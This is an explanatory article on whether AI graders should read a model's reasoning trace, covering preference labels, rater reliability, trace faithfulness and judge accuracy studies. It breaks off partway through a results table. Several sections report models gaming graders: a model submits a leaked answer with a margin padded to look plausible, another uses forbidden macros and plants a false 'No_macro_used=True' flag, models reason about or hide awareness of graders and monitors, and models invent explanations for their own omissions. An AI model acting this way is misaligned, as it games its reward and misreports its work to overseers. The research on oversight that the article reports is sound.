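# Should graders see a model's reasoning? Reasoning traces, reward models and the reliability of preference labels

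## What is a reasoning trace, and who grades a model's work?

Many AI language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, a chain of thought or thinking. A grader then decides how good the answer is. The grader may be another language model, a model built to score answers, a computer program or a person. It may read both the trace and the answer, or only the answer. Whether the grader sees the trace affects how accurate the grades are. It can also affect the models being graded, because developers use grades to train them.

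### Prompt, trace and answer

In an invented example, a user types the prompt x: "How many days after 20 February 2024 is 5 March 2024?" The model writes a trace c: "February has 28 days, so 8 days remain after the 20th. Add 5 days in March. That makes 13." It then gives the answer y: "13 days." The right number is 14, since 2024 was a leap year. Someone who reads only the answer has to redo the calculation to catch the error. With the trace, they may spot it in the first sentence, or they may accept the answer because the rest of the arithmetic is sound.

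The model that produces c and y is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns from rewards. An answer-only grader is given x and y, and a trace-reading grader is also given c. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) compared the two by having the same judge rule on the same answer with and without the trace. Any difference between the two verdicts measures the trace's effect.

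Developers train reasoning models to think at length in text before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this text, the reasoning trace, as working memory that the model needs for hard problems. But the trace is an incomplete record and may omit what drove the answer. Faithfulness is how far a trace states the real causes of an answer, and monitorability is how well a reader can use the trace to predict or detect the model's behaviour.

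When OpenAI released a preview of its o1 reasoning model on 12 September 2024, it hid the raw traces from users and showed them a model-written summary instead. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company's announcement, cites user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace as reasons. A trace can expose, say, an attempt to manipulate the user only if the model writes it freely, so the company "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". OpenAI hides the trace because, without that training, it may contain things the company does not want to show the public. OpenAI acknowledged that this had disadvantages, and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took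 "competitive advantage" to mean keeping other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning, and was unhappy with the decision.

OpenAI did release the raw trace with its gpt-oss models in August 2025, but only to the people who build on the models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) advises these builders not to show the trace to end users, since it may contain harmful content or reveal the builder's own instructions to the model. These decisions about users don't settle what a grader should see, because a developer can hide a trace from every user and still feed it to the model that scores the answers.

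### Three kinds of grader

An AI judge is a language model with instructions for grading. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a well-known set of instructions from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The judge receives a user's question and two assistants' answers, writes a short explanation, and ends with a code for "A is better", "B is better" or a tie. It is also told to ignore the order and length of the answers. Other judges grade one answer at a time, either marking it right or wrong or giving it a score.

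A reward model also starts out as a language model, but it usually outputs a single number instead of text. Its developers add a small output layer that computes this number from the model's internal state at the end of the text it is grading, and they train the model on preferences from people or AI judges. In the date example, it might score "14 days" at 2.0 and "13 days" at 0.5.

Human raters are by far the most expensive of the three. According to the textbook, a preference label costs about a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI judge. When a task has a checkable result, a simple program can grade the answer, for example by comparing "13" with "14" and marking the answer wrong.

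An AI judge may also write its own reasoning, which is easy to confuse with the policy's trace. In *Thinking LLMs* (2024), researchers from Meta, Berkeley and New York University trained a model to write thoughts before its responses and gave the judge only the responses. They tried both a reward model that returned only a score and a language model that wrote out a chain of thought before naming the better response. The language model therefore reasoned without seeing the policy's reasoning. How much a judge reasons is a separate setting from whether it sees the policy's trace, and it may matter less than it sounds. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, ran ten AI judges at low and medium reasoning effort and found no meaningful difference in their accuracy or in the direction of their errors. However, those judges were given the verified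 correct answer, which left much less to reason about.

### From preference label to score

A preference label records that one output was better than another, or that an output was acceptable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, participants read one of their own past queries with two responses side by side and picked one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Developers commonly keep only which response was preferred and discard how strongly, which leaves a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

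The chosen answer can still be wrong. If the two candidates are "13 days" and "20 days", a sensible rater picks 13, and a wrong answer enters the dataset as the better one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

Most reward models turn such labels into scores by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item 1 beats item 2 at p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). If each strength is the exponential of a score, so that p = e^r, then dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r₁) gives:

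P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The terms r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers to the prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If "14 days" scores 2.0 and "13 days" scores 0.5, the difference of 1.5 gives a predicted chance of about 82% that a rater prefers "14 days". Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%, because only the difference matters. Equal scores give 50%. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero that separates right answers from wrong ones.

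Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). With the scores above, a rater's correct choice of "14 days" adds a penalty of 0.20, while a mistaken choice of "13 days" adds 1.70. A mistaken label that contradicts the current scores therefore changes them more than a correct label that agrees with them.

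The formula does not specify what the scores depend on. A reward model can score x and y, or x, c and y. The rater who produced the label may have read a trace that the reward model never receives.

### Four uses of a grade

The simplest use of a grade is to measure a model. For the o1 announcement, human trainers voted between anonymised responses from o1-preview and an older model, GPT-4o, and a chart showed the win rates. A grade that is only reported in a chart or table cannot affect the model's reasoning trace. Whether to show graders the trace then depends on whether it makes their verdicts more accurate and on what the test is meant to measure. If the test is meant to predict how satisfied users will be, there is reason to show graders only what users will see.

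Developers also use grades to choose training data. In the *Thinking LLMs* experiments, the policy produced eight outputs for each prompt, the judge scored the responses, and the best and worst became a training pair. Each pair contained the thoughts as well as the responses, so the policy learned from text the judge had not read. Suppose one of eight outputs in the date example forgets the leap day, reaches 13, then adds one "to count the first day" and answers "14 days". The two mistakes cancel, so an answer-only grader passes this output, and the faulty method enters the training set with the right answer. A trace-reading grader might reject it, but it might also reject sound answers whose traces merely look untidy.

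In reinforcement learning, the grade is the reward. The policy answers a prompt, the grader scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) towards higher scores. This cycle repeats many times, so the policy can learn to exploit mistakes the grader makes regularly. If the reward depends on what the trace says as well as on the answer, training puts direct pressure on the trace. OpenAI has warned that models can learn to hide their intent when this pressure is strong. Rewarding only the answer may also change the trace, an effect known as spillover.

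The fourth use is to monitor for misbehaviour without training the model on the result. Korbak and colleagues describe a monitor as an automated system that reads the trace and flags suspicious interactions. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely. The case for showing the trace is strongest here, because the answer may not reveal the intentions the monitor is meant to detect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring traces "can be far more effective" than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

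A developer could therefore reasonably show the trace to a monitor and withhold it from the grader that sets the reward. Keeping the two apart takes some care. Korbak and colleagues note that people who see traces while rating answers may form different preferences, and a reward model trained on their labels can carry those preferences into training even if it is never given a trace. They also suggest that repairing a training environment whenever a monitor catches the model cheating could, over many training runs, favour traces that the monitor does not catch.

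### What makes a label reliable

A label can be flawed because it is wrong, or because it depends on who gave it or when. For questions with a known answer, accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. A grader makes a false acceptance by passing a wrong answer, such as "13 days", and a false rejection by failing a right one.

Accuracy can mislead when most answers are right or most are wrong. Tu and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer 500 factual questions, and it got 23.2% of them right. When the same model judged those answers without seeing the traces, its verdicts were correct 58.2% of the time. A judge that rejected every answer would have been correct 76.8% of the time. Published error rates can also differ widely just because they are percentages of different totals. In this test, false acceptances made up 38.2% of all verdicts but about half of the verdicts on wrong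 answers, and false rejections made up 3.6% of all verdicts but about 16% of those on right answers.

Judges with nearly the same accuracy can err in opposite directions. The ten judges in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study averaged 96.5% accuracy on 600 difficult question-and-answer pairs. False acceptances made up 81.3% of their errors with a bare prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. On the 124 pairs where the judges agreed almost unanimously, false acceptances made up none of GPT-5.5's errors and all of Gemini 3.7 Flash's. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured the answers because another Gemini model wrote them. The 96.5% figure is probably slightly too high, because for most pairs the judges' own majority verdict was treated as correct.

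Many grading tasks have no known answer, so the usual test is whether raters agree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Two raters flipping coins would agree 50% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for chance by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was higher for reports on law (0.503) than for reports on the arts (0.348).

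*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports almost the same result for a separate set of comparisons, with 72.1% agreement and a kappa of 0.421. Single grades on a five-step scale had a reliability of 0.571, below the level statisticians normally accept, while a panel's average grades reached 0.802 on a related measure.

Raters also disagree with themselves. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better. These samples are small, but because of the gap the researchers dropped the slight preferences when they tested their models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, where one annotator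 scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They argue that in cases like this there was no preference to record.

AI judges are inconsistent too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 comparisons 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, and for one comparison the figure was 56%. The models were old by 2026 standards and the answers were deliberately close in quality, so this is nearer to a worst case than a typical one. But *Rating Roulette* (2025) also found inconsistency. The most consistent judge it tested on MT-Bench gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

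A judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by passing the wrong answer "13 days" every time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, says that as a rule of thumb human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are biased but not very noisy. The repetition experiments suggest that AI judges can be fairly noisy too. Human noise does not always cancel out, either. In one dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half, a bias that adding more raters of the same kind would not have corrected. Leaving out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the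 majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

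## What does a trace reveal about the model that wrote it?

Suppose the model in the date example had written a different trace: "I don't remember whether 2024 is a leap year. The grader probably only compares the number, so I won't check. I'll say 14." The answer, "14 days", is right and looks the same as one the model had worked out properly. A reader who sees the trace also learns that the model guessed, skipped a check and was thinking about the grader. The wording may also reveal which company's model wrote it.

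Doubts, guesses, skipped checks and shortcuts in a trace show a grader where to look for errors and how much the answer depended on luck. Reasoning about the grader is about the model's aims and how it sees its own situation. It doesn't make a right answer wrong, but it is relevant to predicting how the model will behave when nobody is grading it. A trace can also reveal the model's identity and writing style, which should not affect the label.

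Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an incident in which the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It accidentally retrieved the answer with a search query that was too broad. The model then submitted the leaked number and widened the margin of error around it, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Someone who read only the answer would have seen a good estimate with a sensible margin of error.

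### When a trace can help

Let L be the true label, for instance whether an output deserves to pass, and let X, Y and C be the prompt, the answer and the trace. The trace can help a grader only if

I(L; C | X, Y) > 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information between the label and the trace. In words, it is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the grader knows the prompt and the answer, minus the uncertainty that remains when the grader knows the trace as well:

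I(L; C | X, Y) = H(L | X, Y) − H(L | X, Y, C)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

A trace reveals what a model did only if it contains that information and the grader can extract it. In an invented example, a coding agent reports 100 times that all tests pass, having fixed the code in 80 cases and deleted the failing test in 20. The reports are identical, so a grader who sees nothing else has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each one, and accepting them all produces 20 false acceptances. If the trace mentions the deletion in 10 of the 20 bad cases and in none of the good ones, it reduces the average uncertainty by 0.27 bits, to 0.45, and a grader who uses it makes only 10 false acceptances. A grader who skims past the mention of the deletion still makes 20.

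If the label simply means "correct", the prompt and the answer "13 days" are enough to establish that the answer is wrong. The trace adds nothing for a grader with unlimited time and knowledge, so the formula gives zero. Real graders can't work everything out, so what matters for them is how much the trace reduces their own uncertainty. The trace can also mislead them. Tu and colleagues found that weak judges pass more wrong answers when they see the reasoning behind them.

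If one model is right more often than another, knowing which of them wrote an answer is some evidence of whether the answer is right. But a grader who relied on this would be scoring the model's reputation, and a comparison between the two models would partly confirm what the grader already believed.

### Can readers find the steps that matter?

Most traces are in plain language, but even a careful reader may not be able to see from them how the model reached its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this on mathematics problems. They cut off a model's reasoning after each step, had the model finish the problem 50 times from that point, and recorded the share of attempts that reached its original answer. They defined a step's importance as the change in that share from before the step to after it.

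In one trace, the model wrote twice, in almost the same words, that it might have made a mistake. Nothing changed the first time, but the second time it found a sign error, and the chance that it would give its eventual answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

In the main test, only about 2% of steps clearly moved the chance by more than ten percentage points. Language models were bad at identifying these steps, and the best one scored a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training judges for the task helped, but mostly on wrong answers. Among the 0.5% of steps that the better trained judges ranked as most important, 55–60% really were important when the final answer was wrong, against 8–16% when it was right. Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than the steps that lead to a correct solution. These traces came from a small model with its long-reasoning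 mode turned off, so the exact figures may not apply to larger reasoning models.

A grader may be able to reject a faulty output by finding one broken step, without knowing which steps drove the answer. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 mathematics solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. A language model then rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps. Three AI judges tried to detect the change, first by checking the altered step against the steps before it, then by reading the whole solution. They also judged the original solutions.

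| Judge | Broken steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Broken solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

When the judges read the whole solution, which is closer to what a trace-reading grader does, they found fault with 40–55% of the sound solutions. They also identified the exact broken step in only 55.8–68.0% of cases. A grader that failed every output with a suspected flaw in its trace would wrongly reject many outputs.

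The judges were even worse at noticing missing steps. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges still gave the solutions an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness. All three judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. On the other hand, the typical solution in this test had only 13 steps, while Du and colleagues counted hundreds of steps, and sometimes over a thousand, in the traces of a small model with its long-reasoning mode on.

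### Do models disclose what steered them?

A trace can leave out the real cause of an answer even when every step in it is sound. Researchers usually test for this by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether the trace mentions the professor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small models and found that the trace didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the switched answers. When the hint was a pattern of black squares or a piece of metadata, almost no trace mentioned it.

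Zaman and Srivastava nevertheless argue that the test mistakes incomplete traces for unfaithful ones. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of simultaneous operations, and any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. They offer three pieces of evidence:

- They replaced traces that omitted the hint with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%, so those traces had been doing real work.
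- They sampled many traces for the same question. For one model, the chance that at least one trace in 16 mentioned the professor was close to 90%. It stayed below 50% for the other two models, and it hardly rose at all for the squares and the metadata.
- They measured how the hint's influence reached the answer and found that part of it passed through traces that never mentioned the hint. A hint towards B might, for example, lead the model to recall facts that favour B.

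This is a good reason not to dismiss a trace as fiction because it omits something. It helps a grader less, because graders normally see only one trace per answer. If 10 out of 100 traces mention the hint, a random sample of 16 has an 84% chance of including at least one that does, but a single trace has only a 10% chance of mentioning it. And if the hint worked by changing which facts the model recalled, the grader sees an argument for B with no sign that the hint led to it.

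Asking a model afterwards what shaped its answer is no substitute for reading its trace. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the traces of three open models. The prompts asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The inserted thought was to leave out an obvious candidate (Einstein, in this example), either for a mild reason or out of hatred for humans. The models normally included that candidate more than 99% of the time, but with the inserted thought they did so only 7% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reason.

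Hao and colleagues then asked the models why the name was missing. After the hateful reason, the three models admitted the real cause in 1.0%, 5.1% and 17.9% of cases. After the mild one, they admitted it in 14.2%, 35.3% and 70.9%. Otherwise they tended to make up a respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a diversity of fields. In this experiment the trace contained the real cause even when the explanation to the user left it out, so a grader could have caught the omission only by reading the trace.

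### Reasoning about the grader

Some models write about being graded without being prompted to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examines traces from part of the reinforcement learning that went into o3, before any safety training. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, tests or oversight that aren't part of the task's scenario. For instance, when given an impossible programming task, the model wrote about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. During this part of training, the share of safety-test samples in which the model mentioned a possible test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%.

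A grader may not recognise this reasoning even when it appears in the trace. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was overseeing or scoring it, and the researchers spotted these terms only through extensive manual reading.

Metagaming can also disappear from a model's traces. In a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, 54.9% of samples from late in this training contained metagaming, and the model misbehaved in 95.2%. In the released o3, metagaming appeared in 2.7% of samples and misbehavior in 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had begun to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write its metagaming down.

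Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore looked for a measure that doesn't depend on the trace. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming. They took saved copies of a model from different points in o3's training, known as checkpoints, and made two versions of each. One version trained on invented articles and papers according to which graders reward a certain coding style while the developer wants the opposite style. The other version trained on the reverse. The "grader gap" is the difference in how often the two versions use the style:

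grader gap = rate when the grader likes the style and the developer doesn't − rate when the developer likes it and the grader doesn't

If the first version used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The comparison matters because a model might pick up a style just from reading about it.

The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed small. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

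Sometimes the trace does show that a model is choosing its answer to satisfy a grader. A user asked one late checkpoint for a random odd number, while a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. But Højmark and colleagues consider traces a poor way to measure this tendency, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

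Anthropic has looked for such unwritten beliefs in its models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. For Mythos Preview, it used a tool that turns activations into short text descriptions. In simulated conversations that test the model's behaviour, 7.6% of its turns showed awareness of being tested, and in most of these neither the trace nor the answer mentioned it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In records of real coding work, the tool found signs of this awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns.

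Anthropic also describes a training task that forbade macros, small programs that automate steps. The model used macros anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The tool's descriptions mentioned fooling an automated checker, but the model's text contained no reasoning about grading. Anthropic didn't test whether this hidden reasoning caused the behaviour.

In its June 2026 safety report, Anthropic found that a version of Claude Mythos 5 was often aware of the grader in some coding tasks used for training. This awareness increased as training went on, but the model almost never put it into words. A monitor that read only the traces flagged far fewer episodes than a tool that read the model's activations. Most of the awareness seemed to be a harmless background belief that a grader existed, but in some episodes the model appeared to be working out how to please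 the grader.

When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness, the model less often presented small decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct or said it had followed the instructions, and its reward fell. So the model was shaping the text it showed to users partly for the grader, and a reader could seldom have learned this from the trace.

Anthropic warns that the tool can produce false descriptions, though a second method based on activations gave broadly similar results here. Even if the exact rates are wrong, a grader can't assume that a model wasn't thinking about grading just because its trace doesn't mention it.

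### Identity and self-preference

Information about who wrote a text can change a judge's verdict without appearing in the judge's stated reasons. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave two AI judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They attached invented labels attributing each text to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source, then swapped the labels without changing the texts. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels credited it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, but 44% of the time when the labels were reversed. For stories, swapping "human" and "language model" changed how often Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first story from 83% to 61%.

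The judges also had to give a brief reason for each choice. None of the reasons mentioned the labels; they cited clarity, fluency or completeness. Some of the other shifts were only three to seven points on 100 pairs, too small to support much of a conclusion, but the larger ones are hard to attribute to chance.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the experiment to six judges and more kinds of label. Again, the judges hardly ever acknowledged the authorship labels. When labels dated a text to 1950 or 2025, two judges were exceptions. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted towards the newer label by 37 and 32 points. On stories, both models almost never mentioned the dates but still favoured the newer label.

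The style of a trace can reveal which model wrote it. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your thoughts tell who you are*, had a language model list the habits that distinguished one model's traces from another's, and trained a simple classifier on the lists. Small models reasoned in circles more often, for example, and a model specialised in code sometimes wrote Python functions to solve mathematics problems. Given a trace from one of two models, the classifier identified the right one 80–100% of the time when the models differed substantially in size, family or speciality, but did worse when they were closely related.

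*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It describes an attempt to identify which of ten candidate models had supplied the training text for seven others. The attempt succeeded for all seven when the supplier's traces were available, and for none when only its final answers were.

A model can still be identified from its answer when the trace is withheld. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites a classifier that identified which of five chat systems had written an ordinary response 97.1% of the time. Formatting alone, such as headings and bullet points, gave 73.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

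If a judge can recognise its own style, it may favour its own work. This bias, known as self-preference, is hard to measure because a judge that scores its own answers highly may simply have written better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores with reference judgements of the same answers and counts only the excess as bias.

The idea that seeing a trace triggers self-preference is still an inference. The classifier experiments show that a trace can identify its author, but they didn't involve verdicts from judges. Judges did give verdicts in the label experiments, but only after being told who the author was. The few checks that come closer to testing the idea directly have found no sign of the effect. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), a study of bargaining games, GPT-4o assessed 54 traces each from itself,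 Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek R1. On all four measures, it was more generous than human raters least often when assessing its own traces. The samples were small, and the researchers still recommend using a different model as the judge.

In Tu and colleagues' data, Qwen3-8B passed 88.0% of its own answers to factual questions when it saw the traces behind them. Llama 3.1 8B passed 93.2% of the same outputs and GLM-4-32B passed 87.0%, so Qwen3-8B was not unusually lenient with its own answers. The comparison is rough, though, because the judges also differ in ability, which could hide a modest bias.

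Anthropic tested whether Claude models judge an AI agent more leniently when they believe it is Claude. It showed them records of an agent at work, some of which included unacceptable actions, and attributed each record to either Claude or another company's model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient towards records attributed to Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured those records by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and an earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured them by less than 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

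## Do AI judges label answers more accurately when they see the trace?

Reading the trace makes some AI judges more accurate and others much less accurate. Tu and colleagues found that small judges usually got worse at grading factual answers when they saw the trace, while stronger judges had mixed results. When a strong model had written the traces, even the best judges marked most of its wrong answers as correct.

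### The paired design

Tu and colleagues use a paired design, in which the same judge grades the same answers with and without the traces, and they check both sets of verdicts against the truth. A stricter judge or an easier batch of questions therefore can't explain a difference in accuracy. If the judge rejects the wrong answer "13 days" when it sees only the answer but passes it when it also sees the trace, the trace has misled the judge. The trace has helped if it makes the judge switch from rejecting the correct answer, "14 days", to passing it. Chance still affects the verdicts, because the researchers ran the judges at a setting that leaves some randomness in their replies.

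Qwen3 in three sizes (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the traces and answers. These four models also served as judges, along with two Llama 3.1 models, two GLM-4 models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tu and colleagues classed DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as strong because they were larger and better at answering factual questions.

The questions came from four datasets, 500 from each. Natural Questions contains questions about single facts, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts. GSM8K consists of school math word problems, and MATH-500 of competition math problems. Another model determined which answers were right by comparing each one with the dataset's reference answer.

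Tu and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy, the share of answers the judges passed, and their false acceptances and false rejections. The paper reports both errors as shares of all answers. The rates below instead give false acceptances as a share of wrong answers and false rejections as a share of right answers.

The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. A rejection in this experiment therefore means that the judge was not sure the answer was correct, not necessarily that it thought the answer was wrong.

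### What happened on Natural Questions

Of Qwen3-8B's 500 answers to Natural Questions, 116 were right and 384 were wrong. When the same model judged these answers, it marked about half of the wrong ones as correct without the traces and 329 of them (86%) with the traces. The table gives the rates for this judge and five others, first without traces and then with them.

| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected |
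|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.6% → 28.4% | 77% → 92% | 10% → 3% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 79.4% → 52.8% | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4% → 76.2% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% → 84.0% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The traces made the first three judges more lenient towards both right and wrong answers, and most of the answers were wrong. GLM-4-Z1-32B was the most accurate of the ten judges without the traces, but its accuracy fell by 27 points when it saw them.

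Qwen3-8B lost accuracy mainly by passing wrong answers that it had rejected without the trace, which happened in 34.0% of all cases. One question was about the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns". The trace first placed the song on the wrong album, then gave a consistent account of Amanda Kessel, supposedly a fan who had taken part in the video. The reference answer is Lisa Stelly. Tu and colleagues think traces like this mislead weak judges because the later steps fit together even when the first one is false. They also argue that a judge that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to check the reasoning reliably, since that means verifying many claims instead of one.

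A trace can also contain evidence against its own answer. Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B answered 1958, but its trace mentioned that some sources might give 1957, the reference answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have made better use of such evidence. Seeing the trace led it to accept a wrong answer it had otherwise rejected in only 0.6% of cases, and to reject a wrong answer it had otherwise accepted in 16.6%.

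Claude's higher accuracy is less impressive than it looks, however. With the traces it rejected 51 of the 116 right answers, compared with 11 without them. It came out ahead because there were so many wrong answers to catch. If p is the share of answers that are right, then

accuracy = p × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false acceptance rate)

The traces cut Claude's false acceptance rate by 21 percentage points and raised its false rejection rate by 34. If those rates stayed the same for other mixes of answers, the traces would make Claude more accurate only when fewer than about 38% of the answers were right. Its balanced accuracy, which is its accuracy on an even mix of right and wrong answers, would fall from 81% to 74%, where 50% is chance. DeepSeek-V3.1's balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 73% to 76%, while GPT-4o's fell from 79% to 77%.

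Part of Claude's strictness may come from the wording of the task. Traces often contain hesitation, such as "Hmm. Maybe the answer is 1958", and a judge asked whether it is certain could reasonably take this as a reason for doubt.

On HotpotQA, where Qwen3-8B got 26.6% of the questions right, the traces made DeepSeek-V3.1 too strict as well. It accepted 7% of the wrong answers, down from 16%, but rejected 68% of the right ones, up from 38%, and its accuracy fell from 78.6% to 76.8%. GPT-4o also became stricter, but its accuracy hardly changed.

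### Why a lenient judge can look accurate

The same leniency looks like an improvement when most answers are right. Qwen3-8B solved 94.0% of the GSM8K problems, so a judge that passed everything would be 94.0% accurate. When Qwen3-8B judged the answers with the traces, it passed 99.0% of them, and its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. But it passed 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the traces. This false acceptance rate of 87% is almost the same as on Natural Questions.

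MATH-500 has the same problem, because 84.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers to it were right. Tu and colleagues therefore also tested the judges on a subset of 70 right and 70 wrong answers. On all 500 answers, seeing the traces lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy only from 88.6% to 86.8%. On the balanced subset, its accuracy fell from 80.0% to 56.4%, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 34% to 87%. GPT-4o's accuracy on the subset fell from 95.7% to 90.0%. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest judges, improved from 52.9% to 63.6%, mostly because it stopped rejecting right answers.

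If the policy solves most of the test problems, a judge can score higher just by accepting more answers. A developer could therefore conclude that reading traces helps the judge tell right answers from wrong ones, even if it has only made the judge more lenient. Testing on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, or reporting separately how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, would show whether this had happened.

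### The effect depends on who wrote the trace

Claude's accuracy on Natural Questions improved only with the smallest model's traces. The next table gives the accuracy of four judges on answers from each of the four models, again listing accuracy without traces first.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers | Qwen3-14B's answers | Qwen3-32B's answers | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.2% → 33.2% | 57.8% → 39.2% | 54.6% → 41.2% | 75.8% → 50.6% |
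| GPT-4o | 74.0% → 74.0% | 73.6% → 70.2% | 74.6% → 72.0% | 88.0% → 51.6% |
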